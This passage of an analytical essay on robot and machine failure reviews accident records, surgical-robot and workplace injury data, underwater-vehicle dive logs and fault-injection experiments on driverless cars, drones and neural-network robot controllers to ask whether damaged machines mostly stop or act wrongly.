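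Even the airliner was following a fixed rule. If two spikes arrive half a second apart, the computers catch the first and switch to the remembered value, so the second has no effect. If they arrive 1.2 seconds apart, the second can get through, and the nose drops. The cause was the same throughout, but its effect depended on the timing of the spikes. Nobody in the cabin could observe that timing, so a passenger would notice only that the aircraft flew normally for two minutes, dived, recovered and dived again.

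Many faults can give this impression because an observer sees what the machine does but not the readings it is responding to. The delivery robot with the loose connector would also look erratic, even though its controller was still following the same rule. The same could be true of a humanoid robot that thrashes about, but the cause may be harder to trace if the robot has a learned controller, which is a neural network trained to turn sensor readings into movement.

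One false input, one stuck part or one lost command path is therefore usually enough to explain erratic behaviour. A handful of accidents can't establish how reliable this rule is, but it's a good place for an investigator to start. Even when investigators identify the fault, they may not find out what caused it. The investigators of the Qantas dives explained how the spikes moved the aircraft without learning what set them off, and those at Goodwood didn't know why the link had failed.

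### Accidents are a selected sample

Someone who believes that damaged machines mostly stop can accept all of this. Investigators write long reports about machines that hurt people or nearly do, but nobody opens an inquiry when a robot stops in a corridor and works again after a restart.

Accident files can greatly overstate how often damaged robots act wrongly. Suppose a fleet of robots suffers 1,000 faults in a year. The robot stops in 950 cases and acts wrongly in 50. One of the stops and ten of the wrong actions injure someone. If the files record only injuries, they will contain eleven cases, and ten of those (91%) will be wrong actions, even though wrong actions followed only 5% of the faults.

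The real accidents partly support this objection. The inquiry into the Lohatlha gun found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of that type, according to Semono, so at least nine guns had similar damage without causing a known disaster. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found three cases of an air data unit producing the kind of spikes seen on the Qantas flight. One of the other two involved the same unit on the same aircraft two years earlier. Only the 2008 spikes led to a dive, the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft. Without the dive, far fewer people would have heard of the spikes.

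The type of machine also skews the sample. An airliner can't halt in mid-air, so air accidents are weak evidence of how often a delivery robot would stop safely on a pavement. The robots wrecked at Fukushima skew the sample the other way, towards stopping.

A defender of Leveson's view can answer that she is trying to prevent harm, and that risk depends on more than how often a failure happens. In the invented fleet, a wrong action is 190 times as likely as a stop to injure someone. Wrong actions are rare but cause ten of the eleven injuries, so engineers would be right to work on them first. One accident can also reveal a design gap that every machine of the same type shares.

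People disagree about how to treat rare failures. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau concluded that the design limitation behind the Qantas dives met the certification rules, because such an event was rare enough for its severity. Someone who defines safety as an acceptable probability could say that the system had worked as intended. But the maker of the air data unit had not identified this kind of failure in its safety analysis, so nobody could have soundly estimated its probability beforehand, which is a serious weakness in requirements that rely on such estimates.

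Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, criticises the focus on accidents more broadly. He calls the usual practice Safety-I and argues for Safety-II, which studies how everyday work goes right. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, replies that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Even if she is right about their methods, accident reports still can't show what share of faults lead to wrong action, because that requires counting the harmless faults too.

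## What records of real deployments show

Records that people fill in every time a machine runs are the most useful for counting both harmless and harmful faults. Such records are rare, and most large collections of robot data start from an injury or a complaint.

### 445 dives by one underwater vehicle

Sentry is an autonomous underwater vehicle that the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution uses for deep-sea research. After each dive, its operators write a report that covers what they had planned, what the vehicle did and why the dive ended. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz (2026) analysed the reports on 445 dives, totalling about 5,400 hours and more than 12,000 kilometres. They know of no larger set of robot failures in the literature.

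On 253 of the dives (57%), nothing went wrong before, during or after. On 168 (38%), something departed from the plan but Sentry still completed its mission. The other 24 (5%) ended in an abort. Sentry therefore completed its mission on seven out of eight of the 192 dives that had some kind of trouble.

That works out at one dive with a problem for every 28 hours of running, close to the 24 hours between failures that Carlson and colleagues found for ground robots. But in one of the ground-robot studies, 94% of failures suspended the task until someone made a repair. Much of this difference probably comes from what people counted and where the robots were. An operator beside a ground robot can fix it straight away, whereas nobody can repair Sentry during a dive, so it makes sense for Sentry to carry on if the fault allows.

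The Sentry figures are limited evidence that most faults lead to degraded operation. Thierauf and Scheutz counted any event that differed from the plan as a failure, which could include bad weather, a planner's mistake with the survey coordinates or a shortage of ship time. The 192 dives therefore include some in which the vehicle was not damaged. Hardware, software, the environment and people all contributed to the failures. Mechanical and electrical failures were the most common type, but none of the four sources accounted for a majority.

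A vehicle can also depart from its plan without moving oddly. When it does move oddly, the cause may be something other than damage. On Sentry's dive 510, nothing had broken, but a methane sensor on the outside of the vehicle created more drag on one side than the other. Above 0.6 metres per second, Sentry had trouble steering and wandered well off its survey lines. It still finished the survey at every planned height above the seabed and came back on time. The operators kept later surveys to 0.6 metres per second or less.

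The 24 aborted dives were not necessarily halts either. In several cases, the navigation sensors stopped giving reasonable data and nobody at the surface could correct the vehicle's position. Sentry was then working from wrong information, and aborting the dive was the remedy. Other aborts followed the loss of an actuator, which fits the idea of a machine that stops because a part has failed. Thierauf and Scheutz do label veering off a path, missing a target or repeating a pattern as "deviative" effects. Counting those would come closer to answering the question, but their totals are for mission outcomes.

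They also report that most of the failures were intermittent, such as a program that crashed and restarted by itself or a sensor that briefly went out of range. More than a fifth were constant, and these generally occurred on missions that were aborted. That can't be true of all of them, since a fifth of the 192 failures is 38 and only 24 dives ended in an abort. The pattern is still plausible, because a lasting fault in a critical part is more likely to end a mission than one that clears after a few seconds.

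Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, did the first sorting. They agreed on 264 of 387 classifications (68%). Thierauf and Scheutz settled the other 123 by hand but didn't review the ones on which the models agreed, so they could have missed mistakes that both models made. Many disagreements were about dives on which something went wrong but the mission still succeeded, which GPT-4o classified as failures and Claude as successes. Thierauf and Scheutz counted these as failures, so the split between the 253 trouble-free dives and the 168 others depends partly on definition. The number of aborts probably depends less on it.

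### Surgical robots

A surgeon controls a surgical robot from a console, and the robot turns the surgeon's hand movements into much smaller movements of instruments inside the patient. The robot is not autonomous, but it has motors, sensors and automatic safety checks, and its fault records come closer than Sentry's to distinguishing stops from uncommanded movements.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected problems with medical devices. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman, Leveson and colleagues (2016) used text-analysis software to extract 10,624 reports on robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013, and reviewed the results by hand. Manufacturers and distributors submitted about 98% of the reports. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures over the same period.

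System errors, the closest events to a halt in this dataset, accounted for 536 reports (5.0%). In these cases, the robot's checks detected a problem it could not recover from, and it went into a safety state. Staff could clear some errors by restarting the system, but others ended the robotic part of the operation. Surgeons switched to another technique in 62% of the system error cases.

The nearest thing to wrong action is what Alemzadeh and colleagues call unintended operation, with 1,078 reports (10.1%). It includes instruments that moved without the surgeon's command, instruments that nobody could stop, and instruments that switched themselves on or off. Unfortunately, it also includes instruments that the system did not recognise or that did not work at all, which are failures to act. (The paper's abstract gives 8.6% for this category. That figure matches the share of these cases in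 which surgeons switched technique, so it may be a slip.)

Broken parts were more common than either. In 1,557 reports (14.7%), burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient, and the team usually had to stop and look for them. Another 1,111 described electrical arcing or damage to the covers on instrument tips. In both groups, the robot may have been moving as the surgeon wanted. Nearly half of all reports went into a category called "other", which includes damaged cables and faulty power supplies.

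At face value, unintended operation was twice as common as system errors. But the true ratio depends on how often people report each kind:

true ratio = reported ratio × (share of system errors reported ÷ share of unintended operations reported).

If 10% of system errors and 20% of unintended operations reach the FDA, the two are equally common. If the shares are 10% and 40%, system errors are twice as common. Such differences are plausible because many malfunctions never reach the database. Alemzadeh and colleagues found malfunction reports for 0.46% of procedures, whereas studies by individual hospitals found malfunctions in an average of 3% of procedures, with a range from 0.4% to 8%.

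Reporters classed similar shares of system errors and unintended operations as injuries or deaths: 24 of 536 (4.5%) and 54 of 1,078 (5.0%), respectively. A stop can injure a patient by interrupting the operation, so it is not necessarily much safer than uncommanded movement inside the patient. In one case, an electronic component failed and the system stopped with an error it could not clear. The surgeon continued, holding the camera by hand. The procedure took very long, the gas that kept the patient's body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. Poor training and troubleshooting also contributed.

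The two injury rates are rough, because one report can belong to several categories and the malfunction may not have caused the injury. Still, they suggest that the relative harm of stopping and acting wrongly varies greatly with the machine's task.

These data are old, but a later review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still describes them as the most comprehensive on adverse events. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) uses the same FDA database to examine robotic hip replacements from 2017 to 2021. It reports 546 events, of which 304 (56%) were hardware failures during the operation. A hardware failure could mean that the robot stopped or that it moved wrongly, so these figures don't show which was more common.

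### Robots in factories

*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 confirmed deaths over the 26 years, found by searching a national census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton" and reading the matching descriptions. In 32 of them, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance.

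Layne did not record whether each robot was faulty, so his figures can't separate deaths caused by damaged robots from deaths caused by working robots that moved normally while someone was in the way.

In the few cases that Layne describes individually, the robots seem to have been working normally. In 1984, a worker entered the enclosure of a die-casting robot without shutting off the power, and the arm struck him. Another worker was on top of a robot looking for tools when the moulding machine started its next cycle automatically. A third was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again and crushed him. Layne says that in these cases and a similar one, nobody had properly switched off and locked the machine. In the first robot-related death in the United States, at a car plant in 1979, the robot kept working after its arm struck the worker, and nobody found him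 for another 30 minutes.

Stops may have played a part in some of the deaths. Of the seventeen maintenance cases that include the type of work, twelve involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Workers often do these jobs because the robot has stopped or is about to. This brings them within reach of the arm, and if the power is still on, clearing a jam can let the robot resume its cycle. The fatal movement would then be a normal one, even though a small fault had started the sequence.

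*Robot Accident Investigation*, by Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, describes a Finnish study that found a similar pattern. It covered 25 severe accidents involving robots or similar machines between 1989 and 2006, three of them fatal. In most, the robot made a movement that the worker did not expect, but the study notes that even normal movements can surprise someone whose attention has lapsed. Only about 20% of the accidents happened while the robot was running automatically without disturbance. "Unexpected movement" in an accident report may therefore describe only what the worker knew, not the robot's condition.

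South Korean records come closest to separating injuries involving faulty robots from those involving working ones. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 injuries from 2009 to 2019. It attributes 237 to unsafe behaviour, most often going into a dangerous area, and 132 to unsafe conditions. The second group includes 29 cases linked to troubleshooting, 26 linked to breakdowns and their repair, and 35 of "maloperation", a term that covers both workers' mistakes and robot malfunctions.

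The only category that explicitly includes robot malfunctions contains 9% of the injuries, and some of those were operator errors. The true share of injuries involving faulty robots could still be higher than 9%. If a worker stepped into the enclosure and a faulty robot then started without a command, an investigator could reasonably have filed the case under unsafe behaviour. Lee and colleagues' method also reflects their aim of finding human and organisational causes that companies had overlooked.

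Insurance claims are more numerous but contain even less information about the machine. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims. Three reviewers read each description, usually one to three sentences long, to decide whether a robot was involved. The robot was powered on in 49% of the claims and off in 19%, and the reviewers couldn't tell in the other 33%. A description that doesn't show whether the robot was on is unlikely to show whether one of its sensors was faulty.

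"Robot-related" in the Ohio claims also covers many injuries that could have happened even if the machine had never moved. About a fifth of all the injuries came from overexertion, which includes straining a muscle while lifting robot parts, and another tenth came from falls, slips and trips.

### Drones

Drone accidents should be a good test, because a flying machine has to respond to a fault somehow, but the data have been thin. Layne cites Plioutsias and colleagues (2018), who found that most risk assessments for drones relied on data from manned aircraft. Small drones fly lower, in less controlled airspace, and without a pilot on board to notice a bad reading.

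The usual labels for drone accidents also overlap. "Lost link" refers to a cause, the broken radio connection, while "flyaway" refers to what the drone does next. "Loss of control" can cover almost anything, from a dead motor to a false sensor reading that tips the drone over. The Airspeeder at Goodwood would fit all three labels. A drone that loses its link might fly away, land safely or return to its starting point. Filing all these outcomes under "lost link" hides what the drone did, so each accident needs separate entries for the cause and the movement.

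### The counts side by side

| Record | Cases | How people collected them | Nearest count to a halt | Nearest count to wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry dives (Thierauf and Scheutz) | 445 dives, 192 with trouble | Operators' reports on every dive, sorted by language models and by hand | 24 aborted dives | 168 dives that departed from the plan, some because of weather or planning |
| US surgical robots (Alemzadeh and colleagues) | 10,624 reports | Reports to the FDA, mostly from manufacturers and distributors | 536 system errors | 1,078 unintended operations, including instruments that did not work |
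| US workplace deaths (Layne) | 41 deaths | Keyword search of a national census | None | 32 people struck by a moving robot, faulty or not |
| Korean robot injuries (Lee and colleagues) | 369 injuries | Government statistics and accident investigations | None; 26 injuries linked to breakdowns and repairs | 35 malfunctions of robots or mistakes by workers |
| Ohio claims (Suresh and colleagues) | 1,076 claims | Keyword search of insurance claims, then three reviewers | None; power off in 202 claims | None; power on in 522 claims |

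The ratios of the last column to the one before it, seven to one for Sentry and two to one in surgery, are weak evidence that wrong action is more common, because the Sentry figures describe missions and the surgical categories are mixed. In the Sentry study, trouble of any kind ended about one mission in eight, which is a reasonable estimate for one well-run vehicle. The other records can't be used to make even that estimate for their own machines, because they leave out uneventful days.

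### Why the counts are skewed

The workplace records start from injuries, so, like accident reports, they probably miss more halts than wrong actions, though how many more is unknown.

In surgery, the skew could go either way. A system error interrupts an operation in front of a whole team, so it is hard to ignore, while a brief twitch of an instrument might go unmentioned if the patient is unharmed. But a manufacturer may take an uncommanded movement more seriously than an error that went away after a restart.

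Reporting habits also change over time. The FDA received an average of about 550 reports per 100,000 robotic procedures between 2004 and 2011, and about 1,000 per 100,000 in 2013. The manufacturer had changed its reporting practices in 2012, and the press began to cover the safety of robotic surgery in early 2013. Alemzadeh and colleagues warn against reading the rise in reports as a rise in failures. The rate of injuries and deaths, which stayed roughly constant from 2007, supports their warning.

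Two hospitals with the same robot can produce very different records. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* covers 295 operations in Klaipeda and Feldkirch. Staff recorded a malfunction in 3.4% of them, close to the average from earlier hospital studies, and most malfunctions were in the console, monitor or camera. They also noted limited robot motion in 75 operations and collisions in 23, but most of those notes came from Klaipeda. The robot may have behaved differently there, or the staff may have written down things their colleagues in Feldkirch considered normal.

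Researchers don't agree on what counts as a robot, either. Winfield and colleagues cite a government institute's figure of 61 robot-related deaths in the United States from 1992 to 2015. Layne, who works at the same institute, found only 41 in a period two years longer. He thinks his keyword search missed some cases, and he notes that there is no clear definition of a robot to search for.

The most serious gap is that almost nobody records how the machine moved after the fault. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) found a version of this problem in the severe injury reports that employers send to the US workplace safety regulator, and called for more detailed and structured descriptions. A typical description covers the injury and the task. It might record that an arm struck a technician's shoulder, but not whether the arm was following its programmed path,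 drifting from it or jerking back and forth.

### What a useful log would contain

An incident log could settle how often each kind of failure happens if it included:

- the machine's total running time and every known fault, including those with no visible effect;
- the part that failed, when the fault began, and how somebody established this;
- the sensor readings, the commands to the motors and an independent measurement of the machine's actual movement, from shortly before the fault until the machine was at rest or working normally again;
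- what ended the episode, such as the machine's own checks, a flat battery, a wall or a person with a stop button;
- any injury or damage, in a separate entry from the movement.

The independent measurement matters because a robot with a bad speed sensor would log the wrong speed. Knowing what ended the episode matters because a runaway robot can seem to have stopped by itself if a person presses the stop button after one second. Recording harm in a separate entry would let reviewers classify each movement without knowing whether anyone had been hurt, so that an injury would not bias them.

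Winfield and colleagues propose something similar for robots that work among the public. Their model is aviation, where flight recorders automatically store thousands of measurements and airlines investigate near misses as well as crashes. They imagine paramedics finding an elderly woman on the floor while her care robot wanders around, apparently aimlessly. The robot should have called for help but didn't. Without a log, her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn whether a fault had caused the wandering, or whether the robot always moved like that and had failed to detect her fall.

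Aviation also keeps safety investigations separate from blame and legal claims, so that staff can report their own mistakes. Robot makers would need similar protection before they shared their logs freely, because a company that publishes its faults will look worse than competitors that don't.

A firm answer would also require records of many faults. Even if an operator logged 300 faults and none led to wrong action, the true share that do could still be around 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At the pace of the Sentry dives, one vehicle would need more than 8,400 hours to collect 300 events of any kind, and longer to collect 300 actual faults.

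## What happens when faults are introduced on purpose

In **fault injection**, researchers deliberately introduce a fault, such as a wrong number in the machine's computer, and watch what the machine does. They can produce 300 faults in about a day in a simulator, while one underwater vehicle would have to dive non-stop for nearly a year to record 300 events. Fault injection also avoids the main weakness of field records, because the researchers know what went wrong and when, can repeat the same trip without the fault, and can count the harmless faults along with the harmful ones.

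Most of these experiments introduce computing faults. If one number in a robot's computer changes at random, the program might continue unaffected, crash, or send a wrong command to the motors. People who expect damaged machines to stop would predict mostly crashes, while those who expect them to act wrongly would predict mostly wrong commands.

### How to break a calculation

A computer stores each number as a row of bits, each 0 or 1. Radiation, a dip in voltage or a rise in temperature can flip a bit. In a typical experiment, researchers flip a randomly chosen bit at a random moment and compare the result with a fault-free run. If the fault makes no difference, engineers call it masked. Otherwise the program may crash or hang, or it may finish with a wrong result and no warning, which is called silent data corruption.

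*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several levels at which researchers can introduce a fault. Simulating the chip's internal circuits is the most accurate method, but it is extremely slow, and chip makers don't publish their latest designs. Flipping bits in the instructions of a program running on a real chip is much faster. The quickest method is to change numbers inside a neural network without touching the machinery that runs it.

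Where an experiment introduces faults affects how many halts it can find. Many crashes start when a program accesses the wrong part of memory. An experiment that changes only the network's numbers leaves the memory addresses alone, so it will find few crashes or none.

### Ten thousand random faults in a driverless car

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues used their tool DriveFI to test two complete driving systems, DriveAV from the chip maker NVIDIA and Apollo from the Chinese technology company Baidu. Both systems drove simulated cars with two cameras and a laser scanner.

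In the random tests, the researchers flipped bits in the graphics processor that ran NVIDIA's system. They introduced one fault per drive and ran 800 drives in each of three motorway scenarios. In 7.35% of the drives, the driving software crashed or hung. In another 1.93%, the fault silently changed a command to the throttle, brake or steering. None of the 2,400 drives led to a safety hazard, which the researchers defined as coming within a metre of an obstacle ahead or leaving the lane.

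At those rates, 10,000 random faults would have roughly these effects:

- About 9,070 would change none of the car's commands.
- About 735 would crash or hang the driving software.
- About 193 would send a wrong command, from which the car would recover.

Crashes of the driving software outnumbered wrong commands by almost four to one, which supports the view that damaged machines mostly stop. But the car is still moving when its software crashes. Jha and colleagues expected backup systems to take over but didn't test whether they would.

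The absence of hazards is also limited evidence of safety, because only about 46 of the drives involved a wrong command. Even if 6% of wrong commands were hazardous, a sample of 46 would contain none about 6% of the time.

### Why most faults disappear

A brief fault can have little effect, partly because a driving system keeps recalculating its commands. Production systems do this 60 to 100 times a second, so a correct command soon replaces a wrong one. If a fault makes a car accelerate by an extra 3 metres per second squared for a hundredth of a second, the car's speed rises by 0.03 metres per second, far too little to notice. The simulated cars received new sensor data only 7.5 times a second, but the same fault lasting one cycle would still add just 0.4 metres per second.

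Driving software also combines data from different sensors. If a fault corrupts a camera's distance reading, the software weighs it together with a good reading from the laser scanner. The software then smooths its commands to avoid sudden changes. In a simplified version, the throttle moves a tenth of the way towards each new value. If the throttle is at the correct setting of 0.2 and a fault changes one command to 1.0, the throttle rises only to 0.28 and then starts to fall back.

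As a further safeguard, NVIDIA's system had a separate neural network that detected drivable space. If the software lost track of an obstacle, this network could still keep the car away from it. Some wrong commands also do no harm because the road is clear. A brief burst of acceleration is much less dangerous on an empty motorway than a few metres behind another car.

These defences work best against brief faults. Jha and colleagues also corrupted the throttle command for 30 frames in a row, or about four seconds. In one drive, NVIDIA's system detected that the car was going too fast and braked until its speed was back to normal. In a drive with Baidu's system, a fault of the same length left too little time to stop. Recalculation gives no protection against a permanent fault like the half-speed sensor on the delivery robot, because every new reading is wrong too.

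### One bit flip per flight

A simulated drone did worse in a similar experiment. Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *MAVFI*, flew it through four environments. In each environment, they compared 300 flights in which they flipped a single bit with 100 fault-free flights.

| Environment | Success without a fault | Success with one bit flip |
|---|---|---|
| Farm, no obstacles | 100% | 97.3% |
| Factory | 100% | 91.7% |
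| Sparse obstacles | 95% | 88.3% |
| Dense obstacles | 85% | 75.3% |

The farm result could be chance, since it comes from only eight failed flights. But the success rate fell in all four environments, and it fell most where there were the most obstacles. Many successful flights were also worse than normal. In each environment, the slowest successful flight with a fault took between 63% and 93% longer than normal, so some faults degraded the flight without making the mission fail.

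The drone results differ from those for driverless cars partly because failure was measured differently. A drone that can't find its way to the destination has failed its mission, even if it never comes near an obstacle. Hsiao and colleagues also put equal numbers of faults into the perception, planning and control stages, whereas the random faults in the car fell mostly on whatever the processor did most.

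The harm a fault did probably also depended on how long the drone used the wrong result. Faults in planning and control did more harm than faults in most of the perception software. The drone's map divides space into small cubes, and if one occupied cube wrongly appears empty, its neighbours still show that something is there. But if a fault moves a point on the planned route, the drone may keep flying towards it until an obstacle forces it to plan again.

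Many of these errors were easy to detect. The researchers trained a small neural network to recognise how the drone's internal values normally change over time. When a value jumped too far, the drone recalculated its command. The success rate in the dense environment returned to 84.7%, almost the rate without faults, and the check added less than 0.01% to the computing time. A faulty drone's internal data can therefore show an obvious sign of the fault even when its behaviour looks unpredictable.

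Programming errors can be harmless for long periods too. Katz, Timperley and Le Goues (2022), in *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software*, made small changes, one at a time, to the code of ArduPilot, a popular open-source autopilot. In 1,658 of 1,778 simulated runs (93%), the vehicle still went where it should. They had already discarded runs that crashed immediately, so the figure doesn't show how often a programming error stops the vehicle. In an earlier example of theirs, one command corrupted memory, but nothing visibly went wrong until a different command read it.

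### Wrong plans and wrong movements

Newer robots often split the work between two neural networks. A language model, the planner, breaks a task into steps, and a smaller controller chooses each movement. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well each part tolerates errors, mainly using a software agent that plays the video game Minecraft, where a task such as making an iron sword can take thousands of movements.

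Lowering a chip's voltage saves battery power but causes bit errors, so researchers who wanted to save power needed to know how many errors their agent could withstand. The planner's success rate collapsed when about 2 bits in every 100 million were wrong. The controller's success rate didn't drop noticeably until about 1 bit in 10,000 was wrong, a rate 5,000 times higher.

Some of this gap probably arises because the planner does about 50 times as much arithmetic as the controller each time it runs, so the same error rate gives it more errors. Xie and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first is that the agent uses its planner rarely and its controller at every step, so a bad plan can waste hundreds of movements, while a bad movement affects one step and can be corrected at the next. The second is that several movements would often work equally well.

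The second explanation is about the networks themselves. Large language models produce a few internal values that are much bigger than the rest. They also contain normalisation steps, which rescale a group of values using its average and spread. One large error can distort the average and change every value in the group. In one example from the planner, an error moved the average from 5.36 to 9.93, while in a comparable example from the controller the spread rose only from 7.05 to 7.21.

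The effect also depended on what the agent was doing. Chopping down a tree takes a precise series of blows to the same spot, and success fell abruptly as errors increased. Success fell gradually in tasks involving animals, which move unpredictably anyway. Within the tree task, errors did little harm while the agent was looking for a tree but much more once it started chopping.

A robot with a faulty planner but a working controller could be hard to recognise as damaged. It might walk smoothly to the wrong room and carefully pick up the wrong object, and a bystander could easily assume that it meant to.

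### Why some bit flips crash a program

Chai and colleagues studied language models more closely, though with text tasks and no robot. They flipped bits while six small models answered questions, summarised passages or predicted text. A single flip caused a crash or changed the output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. Independent faults would produce almost the same figure. If each flip has a 21.7% chance of disturbing the run, the chance that at least one of eight does so is 1 − 0.783⁸, or about 86%.

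These rates are higher than those for the driverless car, partly because the researchers counted any change in the text as an error, even if the answer still made sense. A robot might act the same way on either version of a sentence.

For most bit positions, crashes were far more common than silent errors. When the researchers flipped one of the lower bits of a number, the program crashed about 17% of the time and gave a wrong result less than 1% of the time. Much of this difference comes from memory addresses, which programs constantly calculate to find their next piece of data. A wrong address often points outside the memory that the program may use, and the chip then stops the program. But if a flip changes the data themselves, say from 0.2 to 0.7, the chip can't detect the error. In the terms used for sensor checks, a computer has good diagnostic coverage for bad addresses but almost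 none for bad values.

The exception was the second-highest bit of a 32-bit number. Flipping it made two of the model families give silently wrong output about 24% of the time. This bit has such a large effect because of how computers store fractions.

### How the number format changes the result

Computers usually store fractions in floating-point form, which resembles scientific notation. Some bits hold the digits and others hold the exponent, which sets the size of the number. Flipping a digit bit changes the number slightly, but flipping the highest exponent bit can make it enormous. In one case that Chai and colleagues traced, a value of about 0.2 became 6.8 × 10³⁷.

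Many robots store their neural networks as 8-bit integers instead, to save memory and power. Each integer stands for a multiple of some small scale factor. With a factor of 0.01, for example, the integer 50 represents 0.5. The whole range runs from −128 to 127, so no flip can take the value beyond −1.28 or 1.27. The difference is easy to see if a single bit flips in a stored 0.5:

| Bit that flips | 8-bit integer, scale factor 0.01 | 16-bit floating point (bf16) |
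|---|---|---|
| Lowest bit | 0.51 | 0.504 |
| Highest bit below the sign | 1.14 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Sign bit | −0.78 | −0.5 |

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, found the same contrast between number formats in networks that control robots. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. With one such model stored in the 16-bit format, ten or more random flips produced invalid output. One bit in sixteen is the highest exponent bit, so ten flips have roughly an even chance of hitting at least one. Flipping that bit produces a number so large that further arithmetic can exceed the format's range, and the computer then returns a code meaning "not a number". With the model stored as 8-bit integers, 300 random flips changed the robot's movements by only about half a percent of their usual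 size.

The number format affects how a damaged robot fails. Invalid output is easy to recognise, so a robot that checks for it can stop. A robot with the same damage to an 8-bit model will probably keep running without detecting it.

The protection covers only the stored numbers. While the chip adds up thousands of products, it keeps the running total in a longer format, where a flipped bit can still cause a large error. The chip design in Xie and colleagues' study uses 24 bits for these totals and replaces any total outside the normal range with zero, which is also wrong but usually does less damage.

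### Random damage and chosen damage

In other experiments, researchers looked for the most harmful faults instead of picking them at random, and they got very different results.

Jha and colleagues searched for dangerous faults using a safety margin, the distance the car could travel before hitting something minus the distance it needed to stop. They recorded fault-free drives with Baidu's system in three city scenarios, then used a statistical model of the driving system to predict which faults would use up the margin, and when. They considered 41 types of fault, such as setting the throttle to maximum or making a detected pedestrian disappear, and each scenario had 2,400 video frames. Testing all 98,400 combinations of fault and frame for one scenario would have taken 615 days, but the model took under four hours to predict 561 dangerous faults across all three scenarios. When the researchers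 tried these in the simulator, 460 (82%) caused a hazard, nearly always an accident involving a pedestrian.

All 460 faults were in 68 of the 7,200 frames. In many of these frames, the car had just detected a pedestrian or was starting to brake. In the scenario with no other vehicle directly ahead, the model found no dangerous faults.

Comparing the 82% directly with the zero hazards from random bit flips would be misleading. The researchers flipped random bits in NVIDIA's system but introduced the chosen faults in Baidu's, where a software mismatch kept them from flipping bits. The chosen faults also replaced a whole command or detection, which is much more drastic than flipping one bit. A fairer comparison is with another test, which gave randomly chosen parts of both systems a random wrong value for a single frame. That test also caused no hazards.

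These findings are compatible because dangerous combinations exist but are rare. The three scenarios had about 295,000 combinations, so 460 hazards is roughly one in 640. The model may have missed some hazards, but a random search would still need hundreds of attempts, on average, to find one.

Gao and colleagues found an even greater difference between the effects of random and selected bit flips in models that control robot arms. Without faults, one model completed 88% of its simulated tasks. After 300 random flips it completed 80%, but the drop was probably chance, since five repetitions of the random test averaged 90%. After three selected flips it failed all 50 attempts. The researchers chose these flips by using their full access to the model to estimate which stored bits most influenced the robot's movements. Models that generate movements by a different, gradual method took about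 100 to 300 selected flips to disable.

The tests also included a real robot arm, which had to put a block in a bowl. Software changed the stored values to imitate the flips, so the test doesn't show that anyone could cause those flips physically.

| Test | No faults | Random faults | Chosen faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars in simulation (Jha and colleagues) | No hazards | No hazards in 2,400 drives with one bit flip each | 460 hazards from 561 corrupted values, in a different system |
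| Robot arm in simulation (Gao and colleagues) | 88% success | 80% success after 300 flips | 0% success after 3 flips |
| Real robot arm (Gao and colleagues) | 14 successes in 20 | 16 in 20 after 100 flips | 0 in 20 after 100 flips |

Random flips did slightly better than none on the real arm, which can only be luck with so few attempts.

Unlike the brief faults in the driverless car, all the flips in the arm experiments were permanent, so the model used the damaged numbers at every step. The random flips still did little harm. A model with seven billion 8-bit numbers contains 56 billion bits, and 300 random flips change about one in 190 million of them. The selected flips did harm because of where they were. They changed each movement only moderately, but the errors built up over roughly 200 steps until the task failed.

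One study found that three wrong bits can disable a robot, but that 300 are likely to make no difference. Engineers need both findings, the likely outcome to help estimate how often robots will fail in service and the worst cases to show where protection would do the most good. Gao and colleagues found that shielding a well-chosen 3.1% of one model's numbers kept its success rate at 60%, even after they flipped 100 newly selected bits among the rest. Shielding a random 3% hardly helped.

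A saboteur might look for the bit whose change would do the most harm, but would need detailed knowledge of the model and a way to alter the robot's memory. Faults caused by wear, heat or radiation aren't targeted in this way.

Real damage affects some bits more than others. Xie and colleagues calculated which bits would fail as a chip's voltage dropped. The higher bits of a sum failed more often, because they depend on longer chains of carried digits and so take longer to settle. Errors in these bits also change the result most. A worn or underpowered chip could therefore make more serious errors than tests with evenly spread bit flips suggest.

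### What these experiments leave out

Apart from the 60 attempts with the real arm, all the robots, cars and drones in these studies were simulated. A simulator can count only the accidents its scenarios allow. In Jha and colleagues' drives, for example, the car never changed lanes and no vehicle followed it. A fault that made the car brake hard for no reason therefore could not cause a rear-end collision, although it could on a busy road.

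Most of the faults were also brief, though even a brief fault can have lasting effects. If a single particle did cause the false values on the Qantas flight, it left the air data unit in a bad state that frequent recalculation did not clear.

The experiments introduced only computing faults, and those on cars and drones assumed that error-correcting codes protected the main memory. Nobody cut a sensor wire or jammed a motor, so the results are weak evidence about mechanical damage. They also don't show what a learned controller does when a robot loses a leg or faces a situation unlike any in its training.

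Even the best of these studies mostly record whether the machine succeeded, its software crashed or it came too close to something. An arm that never puts the block in the bowl might freeze above the table, drift slowly to one side or thrash about, and its success rate would be zero in each case.

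## How a safe stop is built and how it can fail

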